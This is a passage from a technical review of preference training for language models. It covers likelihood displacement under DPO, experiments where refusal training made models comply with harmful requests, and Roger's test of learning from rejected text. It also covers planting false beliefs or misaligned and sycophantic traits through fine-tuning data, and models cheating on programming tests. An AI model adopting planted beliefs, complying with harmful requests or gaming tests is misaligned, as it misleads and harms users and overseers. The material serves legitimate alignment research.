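$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\Delta_\theta(y^-)-c\,\max\big(0,-\Delta_\theta(y^+)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The last term is a penalty of strength $c$. It is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and it grows with each nat the response falls below that level. If the preferred goldfish poem has fallen by 10 nats and the rejected one by 30, the ordinary DPO loss is only 0.13, even though the preferred poem has become less likely. With $c$ at 5, the DPO-Positive loss is 3.05, which strongly pushes the model to make the preferred poem more likely again.

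### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested the early explanations by removing the conditions those explanations depended on. In each prompt, they asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say, and they required a one-token answer. After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

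| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

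The experiment used a single prompt and single-token answers, so neither a large dataset nor long, overlapping responses can explain the drop in probability. SFT isn't necessary for the drop either. Without it, the probability of "Sure" still fell from 0.99 to almost zero in Llama-3-8B, but tokens with a different meaning became noticeably more likely only in Gemma-2B.

The reversal from "No" to "Yes" was brief in OLMo-1B. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 the largest gains were for "no" and "No" with a space in front, at 0.90 and 0.09, which left almost nothing for "Yes". A language model treats a word with a leading space as a separate token, so these outputs were not in the training pair. The model ended up giving the preferred answer in a different spelling. In Gemma-2B the reversal was rare, and "Yeah" was among the three outputs that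 gained most in only one run of ten.

To study full-length responses, Razin and colleagues selected subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at five levels of their CHES similarity score and trained on each subset separately. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the subsets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. When they instead sorted the pairs by edit distance to test Pal and colleagues' explanation, preferred responses became more likely in nearly every subset.

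### Refusals that gave way to compliance

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to make them refuse dangerous requests. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour, and held back 15% of them for testing. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the answers when both had the same label. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts, the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals.

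One pass of DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on the test prompts. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by an average of 48 nats in Llama and 59 in Gemma.

One prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred and rejected responses, both written by Llama before training, were refusals that offered other help in slightly different words. After training, Llama wrote the email instead of either refusal. Training had lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, but the preferred one also became less likely, and the probability shifted to an email the model could already write.

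In a further run, Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both answers were refusals, and refusal rates dropped just as they had with the full dataset. Unless the judge had mislabelled some answers, these models saw no harmful responses during DPO, so their later compliance must have come from capabilities they already had. A harmful answer can therefore become more likely during preference training without being one of the rejected answers or even resembling one.

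The researchers compared three ways of preventing the drop. One added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher log-likelihood for the preferred response. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third replaced the models' own answers with responses from various other models, pairing one that human raters had labelled a refusal with one labelled a non-refusal.

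| Training | Change in preferred responses, Gemma (nats) | Change in preferred responses, Llama (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred refusals kept losing probability, so the models must have been moving towards refusals with different wording. The likelihood of one particular refusal is therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses. The benefit of filtering disappeared when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

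The experiment was severe in two respects. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, fifty times the rate in their single-token tests, and most of their dataset paired near-duplicate answers. Developers who pair each refusal with a compliant answer, as the Index SLM team did, give DPO a much clearer contrast. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training.

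### The source of the responses

Yan and colleagues measured how likelihoods change when the responses come from different sources. The three Ds of their title stand for a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They derive the first from the loss's derivatives with respect to the two response probabilities, whose ratio is

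$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

If the preferred response is a thousand times as likely as the rejected one, the DPO loss is a thousand times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the preferred response's. This imbalance disappears on the log scale, where DPO gives the two responses equal weight, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size.

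Their toy model, a small network choosing among ten responses to each of four prompts, showed all three effects. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, while the probability of responses outside the dataset rose. Real models, which usually train on each pair only once or a few times, changed much less. The researchers trained Baichuan2-33B on competition mathematics. The preferred responses came from the model itself or from the dataset's worked solutions, and the rejected ones came from the model itself or from a weaker Qwen model. The table shows the average log-probability per token before and after DPO.

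| Preferred from | Rejected from | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | the model | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| worked solutions | the model | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| the model | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| worked solutions | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

Preferred and rejected responses both became less likely only when the model had written both, and the drops were small. For a 300-token solution, log-likelihood would fall by about 0.8 nats for the preferred response and about 1.1 for the rejected one. In the third row, the log-likelihood of a rejected response of the same length would fall by 94 nats, while the preferred response would become slightly more likely. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern of rises and falls. Displacement is therefore common in DPO but not inevitable.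 It is also not always a sign of damage, since the setting where both responses became less likely gave the best mathematics scores.

### Changing the loss

Yan and colleagues suggest weakening the push against rejected responses by giving each response its own $\beta$. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, arrived at the same idea in a different form, multiplying the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

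$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-f\,\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big]\Big)$$

The two losses are identical when $f$ is the ratio of the two values of $\beta$. In their main test, Yan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for preferred responses and 0.08 for rejected ones, so $f$ was 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also examined why pushing the rejected response down less strongly should help. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one when their gradients have a positive inner product. In a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs in the UltraFeedback test set. Many pairs are close in wording. For example, one preferred answer in the dataset is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected answer is almost the same sentence without "the protagonist".

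Small changes to $f$ had large effects. Yang and colleagues found that perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on the preferred test responses was 19.0 after DPO but 4.5 after training with $f$ at 0.95, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text. This is probably because the upward and downward pushes almost cancel on wording that the two responses share, so a slight change in their balance determines whether that wording becomes more or less likely.

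Making the preferred responses more likely did not reliably improve the model's answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades conversations, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.44 with $f$ at 0.95, and 6.74, its best score, with $f$ at 0.9. Lowering $f$ to 0.5 made the preferred responses more likely still, but the score fell to 6.12. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a smaller $f$ also makes the model worse at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one.

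Cho and colleagues take a different approach in Bounded-DPO. Where the DPO loss has the current model's probability for the rejected response, they substitute a mixture of the current and reference models, with weight $\lambda$ on the current one. In terms of log-ratios, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\log\big(\lambda\,e^{\Delta_\theta(y^-)}+1-\lambda\big)\big]\Big)$$

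As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the inner logarithm approaches $\log(1-\lambda)$. When $\lambda = 0.5$, suppressing the rejected response can therefore improve the bracket by no more than 0.69 nats, and any further improvement has to come from the preferred response. So for a single pair whose loss never rises, the preferred response's probability cannot fall below half its original value.

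The next table shows the four losses applied to the goldfish poems, with $\beta = 0.1$, $c = 5$, $f = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Loss | Preferred +4 nats, rejected −16 | Preferred −10 nats, rejected −30 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.13 | 3.05 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.49 | 1.26 |

Cho and colleagues compared DPO, DPO-Positive, Bounded-DPO and DPO with an SFT term by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and the rejected one fell further. The other three losses raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. The SFT term drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. With common settings, this term pushes the preferred response at least ten times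 as hard as the DPO loss does, and its strength stays constant while DPO's weight shrinks.

In separate runs with the usual training schedule, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of this size are weak evidence that Bounded-DPO is better.

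They also found that the combined probability of the two responses fell under DPO, which they interpret as probability moving to responses outside the dataset. But the combined probability of two particular long texts is tiny even before training, so nearly all the probability already belongs to other responses. The decline is therefore weak evidence about which of those other responses became more likely. The refusal experiment is more informative because the researchers sampled new answers and read them.

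### Penalizing wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, and the program gives correct ones a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The model writes every penalized answer itself, so this method avoids the very unlikely rejected texts that cause the worst squeezing.

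In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem, using either only the correct solutions or only the wrong ones. They then measured Pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

| Training | Pass@1 on MATH | Pass@256 on MATH |
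|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

The model that trained only on its own mistakes became 12.5 percentage points more accurate on the first attempt, although no update had directly reinforced a correct solution. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts (Pass@256) was the same as before training. This is what we would expect if penalizing some answers makes other answers that the model could already write more likely. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder competition, Pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, which is only two more problems.

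Zhu and colleagues support this interpretation with a gradient calculation. If a wrong token has probability $p$, a step lowers its logit in proportion to $p(1-p)$ and raises that of every other token $i$ in proportion to $p\,p_i$, so the tokens that were already more likely gain more. A wrong token with a probability near one, such as an obvious grammatical ending, barely changes, so penalizing a wrong solution does little harm to the model's grammar. Very unlikely tokens also barely change. The DPO step lacks the factor of $p$ and therefore strongly penalizes even improbable text. The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training divides by the token's old probability, which removes this factor from each step, but the model rarely samples improbable tokens, so they are still rarely penalized.

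Their second model, Qwen3-4B, gives more direct evidence about prior capability. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, it solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. The researchers trained it in non-thinking mode. Penalizing wrong answers raised its score to 94.0%, close to what it could already reach with a different prompt format. Reinforcing only correct answers produced no improvement.

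Zhu and colleagues inferred from accuracy and gradients what replaced the wrong answers. They did not track which answers became more likely as particular wrong ones became less likely. Both models were from the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics, and a model whose alternative answers are worse might replace one wrong answer with another. Performance also declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding the correct solutions at one-tenth of the usual weight prevented this decline and gave a Pass@1 of 76.6% on MATH, level with PPO.

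### What a low likelihood leaves open

When a log-likelihood falls, the model has become less likely to write one exact text after one exact prompt. It may still be able to produce the same content, as the preferred responses show. The log-likelihood of Llama's preferred refusals fell by 28 nats even in the filtered run, although that run made the model refuse more often. In OLMo-1B, the probability of the token "No" fell to 0.01 while the same word with a space in front replaced it. An equal fall in the log-likelihood of a rejected recipe therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten the recipe.

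A fall in a response's likelihood does not show that the model learned anything from its text. Yang and colleagues measured the likelihood of test responses that were not used in DPO, and both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely on average.

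## Experiments that plant new content in the rejected answers

The most direct way to test whether a model learns new content from rejected answers is to plant something in them that it could not know from any other source. Roger's password experiment, the cleanest test of this kind, found a small effect that depended on unusual training conditions. Experiments from 2026 with false or harmful documents found much larger effects, but the researchers trained their models to reproduce those documents, with warnings attached, rather than avoid them.

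### Passwords that training only pushed down

Roger's main model was Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. He used 2,560 random passwords as rejected responses, or "negatives", and repeated each one 60 times in the training data. Every password followed one of two words, "regular" or "reverse". Roger trained the model to make all the negatives less likely after "regular", and to make 95% of them, the "useful negatives", more likely after "reverse". The remaining 5%, the "held-out negatives", never appeared after "reverse" during training.

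| Passwords | Number | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful negatives | 2,432 | down | up, in the last phase |
| Held-out negatives | 128 | down | none |
| Random passwords | never repeated | up | none |

If the trained model gives the held-out negatives a better-than-chance probability after "reverse", it must be using strings that no training step made more likely.

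Training had three phases. In the first, Roger fine-tuned the model on 8,192 random passwords that each followed the word "regular". The model learned the format, including which 26 tokens could occur, and reached the best average score possible without memorizing passwords, −3.26 nats per token.

The second phase used only DPO, with a random password as the preferred response and a negative as the rejected one. The reference model was the one from the first phase, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Both passwords in a pair came from the same random process, so the model could not tell them apart by tone, length or quality. Each preferred password appeared only once, so memorizing it would not have helped. The model could lower its loss reliably only by learning the rejected strings and giving them a very low probability.

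During this phase Roger froze the weights in the second half of the network, so that only the earlier layers could change. In a longer post about the experiment, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, he explains that no other context could recover the passwords if the network memorized them in its last layer, which turns the internal state into token scores. The paper's results section refers once to freezing the first half, but this is probably a mistake, because the method description and the relevant figure's caption both give the second half, and Roger's reason makes sense only for that half.

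In the third phase, three kinds of training ran at once. DPO continued as before, so the held-out negatives were still losing probability after "regular". The model also trained to write random passwords after "regular" and useful negatives after "reverse", with each of these two losses weighted at one-fifth of the DPO loss. The model could satisfy these objectives either by producing any memorized negative after "reverse" or by producing only the useful ones.

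### What a 13% gain amounts to

Roger's measure was the average log-likelihood per token of the held-out negatives after "reverse", taken at whichever point $t$ of the third phase gave the highest value:

$$\max_{t}\;\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi_t\big(y^{(n)}_l\mid\text{reverse},\,y^{(n)}_{<l}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of held-out negatives, $L$ is 16, and $y^{(n)}_l$ is the $l$-th token of the $n$-th password. Over eight runs with different random seeds, Roger found that the geometric mean probability per token was 13% higher than chance. A t-test gave a p-value below 0.0003, so the gain is very unlikely to come from random variation between runs.

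The probability of guessing a token by chance is 1 in 26, or about 3.8%, and a 13% gain raises this to about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens the gain compounds to $1.13^{16}$, or about seven, which raises the probability of guessing a whole password from 1 in $4\times10^{22}$ to only 1 in $6\times10^{21}$. A program that sampled a billion passwords per second from this model would need about 200,000 years, on average, to produce a particular one.

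The gain corresponds to about 2 of the 52 nats of information in each password. The network had probably stored much more, because in the second phase it learned to recognize negatives well enough to make them extremely unlikely. The word "reverse" brought only a little of this memory into the model's output.

Even a model that remembered all 2,560 negatives perfectly would have had almost no basis for predicting the first two tokens of a password, because roughly 98 negatives begin with any given token and about four begin with any given pair of tokens. The gain must therefore come mostly from the third token onwards.

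Picking the highest point of a noisy curve tends to exaggerate an effect. But Roger's control set of fresh random passwords scored slightly below −3.26 on the same measure, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In each run, the held-out negatives rose above chance for part of the third phase and then fell back. One improvement Roger hoped for was a set-up in which the network settles into using negative knowledge "instead of just passing through it".

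The third phase did not penalize the held-out negatives after "reverse", so a direct penalty cannot explain why the model produced them less often after the temporary peak. A plausible explanation is that the model briefly followed a general rule of producing whatever it had learned to avoid, then memorized the useful negatives one by one, which made the rule unnecessary. Roger did not examine the network's internals, so this is only an interpretation.

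### The conditions behind the effect

Roger removed parts of the set-up one at a time. Without the two prefixes, the held-out negatives did not rise above chance, which is unsurprising because the third phase would then have pushed the useful negatives both up and down in the same context. They also failed to rise when he let all the weights change in the second phase, presumably because the network then stored the passwords in a form it could use only to suppress them.

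The effect also appeared only when fewer than 25% of the negatives were held out. With 5% held out, 19 of every 20 strings that the model had learned to avoid were also strings it had to produce after "reverse", so learning a general rule linking the two would quickly lower the loss. When more negatives are held out, the training data offers less support for such a rule.

Contrasts in the training data seem to help a model learn this kind of conditional behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some fine-tuning examples had little effect alone but taught a model to behave differently in one context when mixed with similar, ordinary examples from other contexts. The ordinary examples probably let the model link the behaviour to the context instead of to the task as a whole. The experiments with language models used supervised fine-tuning, so they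 don't show that DPO works the same way.

Roger also tried other sizes of Pythia, later adding models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and reports that the effect held for only some of them. He guessed that freezing would be less necessary in much larger networks. Nobody seems to have published a replication in the three years since, with Pythia or a larger model. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is possible, but the evidence comes from one researcher and one family of small models, in what Roger calls a "worst-case toy setting".

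### How far the result extends

Roger worried about a less artificial scenario than the passwords. Rejected answers sometimes contain useful material, such as a correct function that appears nowhere else in the training data. If later training rewards the model for writing correct functions, it also rewards using what the model learned from rejected text. The model could then start using rejected material that the developers never wanted to see again, such as an exploitable bug in their own code. The correct functions correspond to the useful negatives, and the bug to the held-out ones.

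Roger illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit. One part of the network recognizes a memorized text and retrieves its next token. Another part raises or lowers that token's score depending on the context. Even if training has only ever used the circuit to lower scores, the network still stores the text, and changing the second part is enough to make the network produce it. A network with such a circuit could achieve far more than Pythia-160M's 13% gain, so Pythia-160M can have learned at most a crude approximation of it.

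Several features of the experiment made memorization more likely than in ordinary preference training. Developers normally train on their preference data once or a few times, not 60 times. Their rejected answers usually differ from the preferred ones in many ways, so the model can suppress them while storing little of their detail. Ordinary training also has no phase like the third, which deliberately taught the model to reproduce most of its rejected answers in another context, although this might happen by accident, as in Roger's example of the correct functions.

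On the other hand, random passwords are unusually hard to reproduce. A model can already produce most of the vocabulary and reasoning in a rejected recipe or proof, and may lack only one ingredient or step. Two nats of new information about that missing piece could then be more useful in practice than two nats about a password. The experiment gives no way to estimate how often this happens.

Roger chose DPO because RLHF would have needed much longer to make the model memorize the passwords. He expected long RLHF runs to give the same result, since DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective. That expectation is doubtful for content the model cannot write itself. In RLHF the model trains on its own samples, and a model guessing at random would write a given password once in $4\times10^{22}$ attempts. It would never receive a penalty for that password unless the developers inserted it into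 the training data. Roger's bug doesn't have this problem, because the model writes the exploit itself.

The reinforcement learning results on mathematics fit this distinction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalizing the model's own wrong solutions refined what it already knew without introducing entirely new behaviours.

Jailbreaks also mostly draw on capabilities the model already had, so Roger does not count them as evidence of negative knowledge. He also distinguishes his result from the "Waluigi effect", a hypothesis that language models are more likely to break a rule after being taught to follow it. That hypothesis concerns behaviour learned in pretraining, whereas the passwords appeared only in fine-tuning.

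Preference data can also carry information that is not in any single answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from a system prompt describing some trait. For each existing preference pair, the method computes how much this prompt strengthens a teacher model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one:

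$$w=\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability and $s$ is the system prompt. The researchers used these scores to select subsets of Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, and trained several other models on those subsets with DPO. These student models became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the system prompt used to compute the scores.

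The students never saw the system prompt, so the information about the trait reached them through the choice of pairs. Someone inspecting the rejected answers one at a time could easily miss this new influence. But the score depends on both answers in each pair, and DPO also made the preferred answers more likely, so the experiment can't show how much the students learned from the rejected answers alone. The trait is also a tendency that the students may already have had to some degree.

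### Documents labelled as false

Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues studied a different way of exposing a model to bad text in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated thousands of documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, saying that its content was false and that nobody should believe it.

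The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions and measured its belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true. Some questions tested whether the model merely repeated the claim or also relied on it in other ways. The belief rate averaged 2.5% before fine-tuning, 92.4% after fine-tuning on the documents without warnings, and 88.6% after fine-tuning on the same documents with warnings, so the warnings made almost no difference.

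The model could understand the warnings, since the belief rate was only 15.3% when the researchers put the same documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The distance between warning and claim did not explain the high rate after fine-tuning either, because that rate stayed about as high when every sentence that mentioned the claim had a denial immediately before and after it. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect.

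Four other qualifiers failed in the same way. Training the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on documents with any one of them raised its belief rate from 12.0% to above 97%. One qualifier described the claims as fiction, and another gave them a 3% probability of being true.

Two changes to the documents worked better. When the annotations also stated what really happened, for instance that Noah Lyles had won the race, the belief rate fell to 39.9%, and it stayed highest for the more plausible claims. The other change was to write new documents with the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The researchers tried this with two claims, and the belief rates were 0% and 7%.

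The 7% came from a claim that an invented man called Brennan Holloway worked as a dentist. The model denied this when asked open questions, but sometimes still supplied "dentist" when it had to fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers suspected that reading about a man who was not a dentist had led the model to associate his name with dentistry. To test this, they masked the loss on words related to dentistry, so the model still read those words but was not trained to predict them. The belief rate dropped to 1.6%. A model can therefore learn a denial correctly and still associate the subject with what was denied, and most of the association in this case came from training the model to write the words.

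Signs of the problem had appeared before *Negation Neglect*, in *Believe It or Not* (2025). Stewart Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of each document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in very implausible claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

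In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) independently repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, using two of Mayne and colleagues' claims and two new sets of invented people and things. The table shows how often the trained models treated the planted content as false.

| Planted content | Plain documents | Documents with warnings | Plain documents, edited updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
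| Brennan Holloway, dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 invented entities | 7% | 12% | 94% |

On average, the warnings did not help here either. The dentist result for plain documents varied too widely between runs to show that the warnings made things worse.

The last column comes from Penman's proposed remedy, a set of small networks that edit the gradient before each update. Penman trained these networks so that the edited updates would make the model describe new documents as fictional. The documents in this condition carried no warning. The trained models could still repeat the invented details, but they usually added that the details were made up.

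### Why the warnings have so little effect

A model that has learned to predict the documents could still answer questions about them correctly. To find out why this doesn't happen, Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two phases on a claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained it on the documents, including their repeated warnings, and on 150 open questions about the claim. The original model, which had not been trained on the claim, generated the answers to these questions.

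With this constraint, the model learned the documents but kept denying the eruption in conversation. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same level as without the constraint. In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, and the belief rate rose quickly. A model can therefore fit these documents equally well whether or not it treats the claim as true, but further training moves it towards treating the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to reach one solution over another that fits the data equally well. They do not settle where it comes from.

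Another small experiment, which the team says is not part of the paper, suggests that the effect depends on what the model has to produce from memory. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked the loss on that paragraph, and trained the model to reply with an ordinary document, with the usual loss on the document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, probably because it could read the claim in the message each time and did not have to store it in its weights.

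### Harmful behaviour with a warning attached

Mayne and colleagues also tested behaviour instead of facts. They generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly and began each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on these texts as plain documents, without the format that marks a conversation. The model became misaligned at rates comparable to a model trained on the same conversations without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training examples. This did not happen with every model they tried.

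*Research note on negated reward hacking*, an informal follow-up on the same Qwen model, used documents describing specific ways to cheat on programming tests. After fine-tuning, the model mentioned these tricks much more often than the original model, whether or not the documents carried warnings. The author then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems whose tests contained errors. The fine-tuned models tended to cheat more than the original, again with or without warnings.

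The models knew the tricks from the documents but did not use them. They mostly wrote programs that looked up the expected answer to each test, which was easier. The cheating rates are weak evidence because each group had only two reinforcement learning runs and results differed greatly between runs. The original model may also have already known the tricks from pretraining.

### Text labelled bad and text pushed down

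DPO treats bad text in the opposite way from the training in these experiments, so the results don't imply that a model will also adopt whatever its developers put in rejected answers, even though "rejected" is a label too. Mayne and colleagues trained their models to reproduce the documents, so each update made both the sentence about Ed Sheeran's victory and the warning more likely. In DPO, the rejected label is not part of the text but determines the sign of the update, so the model learns to make a sentence in a rejected answer less likely.

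The approximation from the theory of gradient updates makes the contrast explicit. As before, let $g(y)$ be the gradient of a text's log-likelihood, $\eta$ the learning rate and $w$ the weight of a DPO pair. A small training step on the text $y$ changes the log-likelihood of some other text $z$ by about

$$+\eta\,\langle g(z),g(y)\rangle\ \text{ in supervised fine-tuning,}\qquad-\eta\,w\,\langle g(z),g(y)\rangle\ \text{ when } y \text{ is a rejected response.}$$

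Let $y$ be a document about Ed Sheeran's gold medal and $z$ the answer "Ed Sheeran" to a question about who won the race. If the inner product is positive, fine-tuning on the document makes the false answer more likely, as in *Negation Neglect*, while using it as a rejected response would make that answer less likely. Adding a warning to the document can change the size of the inner product but not the sign in front of the expression.

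The 88.6% belief rate therefore doesn't show how DPO affects belief in false claims that appear in rejected answers. The immediate effect should be to reduce belief in those claims, although the preferred response also contributes to the update and can complicate the result. In Roger's experiment, too, the held-out passwords became more likely only after a new prefix and further training led the model to reverse what it had learned.

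Denials inside sentences also show that the result depends on what the model learns to write. A model trained to reproduce "Ed Sheeran did not win" learns a true sentence, and it mostly answers questions correctly afterwards. When the warning is separate, the model still learns to write the false sentence word for word.

*Negation Neglect* applies more directly to training steps that raise the likelihood of bad text. These include Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, which fine-tunes the model on the rejected responses before DPO lowers their likelihood, and methods that train on a mix of good and bad text labeled by quality. The result also matters for preferred responses. If a preferred answer repeats a false claim at length and then adds that the claim is wrong, both SFT and DPO would raise the likelihood of the whole answer, including the sentences that state the claim. The correction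 might not carry over to other conversations. A preferred answer that denies the claim within the same sentence should be safer.

Part of the mechanism may apply to both SFT and DPO, since neither normally trains the model to predict the prompt. If the prompt already contains a secret and the rejected answer only repeats it, the model can recognize the secret by comparing the answer with the prompt, so storing it is less necessary. The model cannot do this when the secret occurs only in the rejected answer. The masked-paragraph experiment gives some support for this explanation in SFT, but it did not test rejected answers.

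A direct test would combine the two lines of work. Researchers could put the name and profession of Brennan Holloway, the invented dentist, only in the rejected responses of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset and train a model on it with DPO. They could train a second model on the same data with a different profession in the same places, then have both models complete sentences about Holloway. If the first model gave "dentist" even a slightly higher probability than the second did, or an unusually low one, the information would have come from text it had only been trained against. An unusually low probability is the more likely result after DPO alone, and anyone able to compare the two models' scores could still identify the profession from it.

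## Tests for memorized preference data

Researchers have tested for memorization of ordinary preference data in two ways. Some score a text and infer from the score whether the model trained on it, while others prompt the model and check whether it reproduces the text. Scoring detects a trace of rejected answers after DPO, but little or none after training with a reward model. Prompting has recovered plenty of other training data, but no one seems to have published a test of it on rejected answers.

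### Scoring members and non-members

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a text was in its training data. Texts from the training data are members, and comparable texts from outside it are non-members. A test gives each text a score, which should be higher for members. Researchers usually summarize the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

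Most such tests treat a high probability as a sign that a text was in the training data. For rejected answers, a low probability is the better sign, because DPO makes them less likely. Suppose DPO has lowered the log-probability of the rejected goldfish poem by 16 nats and that of a similar unseen poem by 5. The usual test would rank the unseen poem as the likelier member. If it misranked every such pair, its AUROC would be 0, even though its scores perfectly separate rejected answers from unseen ones.

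Feng and colleagues allow for this. A preferred answer counts as a member if the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models is above some threshold, and a rejected answer if its ratio is below another. For a whole pair, they subtract one ratio from the other and treat a large difference as a sign of membership:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

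They applied the test to two datasets. One contains Stack Exchange questions, each with two answers, and the answer with more votes is preferred. The other is based on IMDB film reviews, and texts with positive sentiment are preferred. For Stack Exchange, the researchers first ran SFT on 80,000 questions with their preferred answers, then used the same data for either PPO or three passes of DPO. The table gives AUROCs with the SFT model as the reference.

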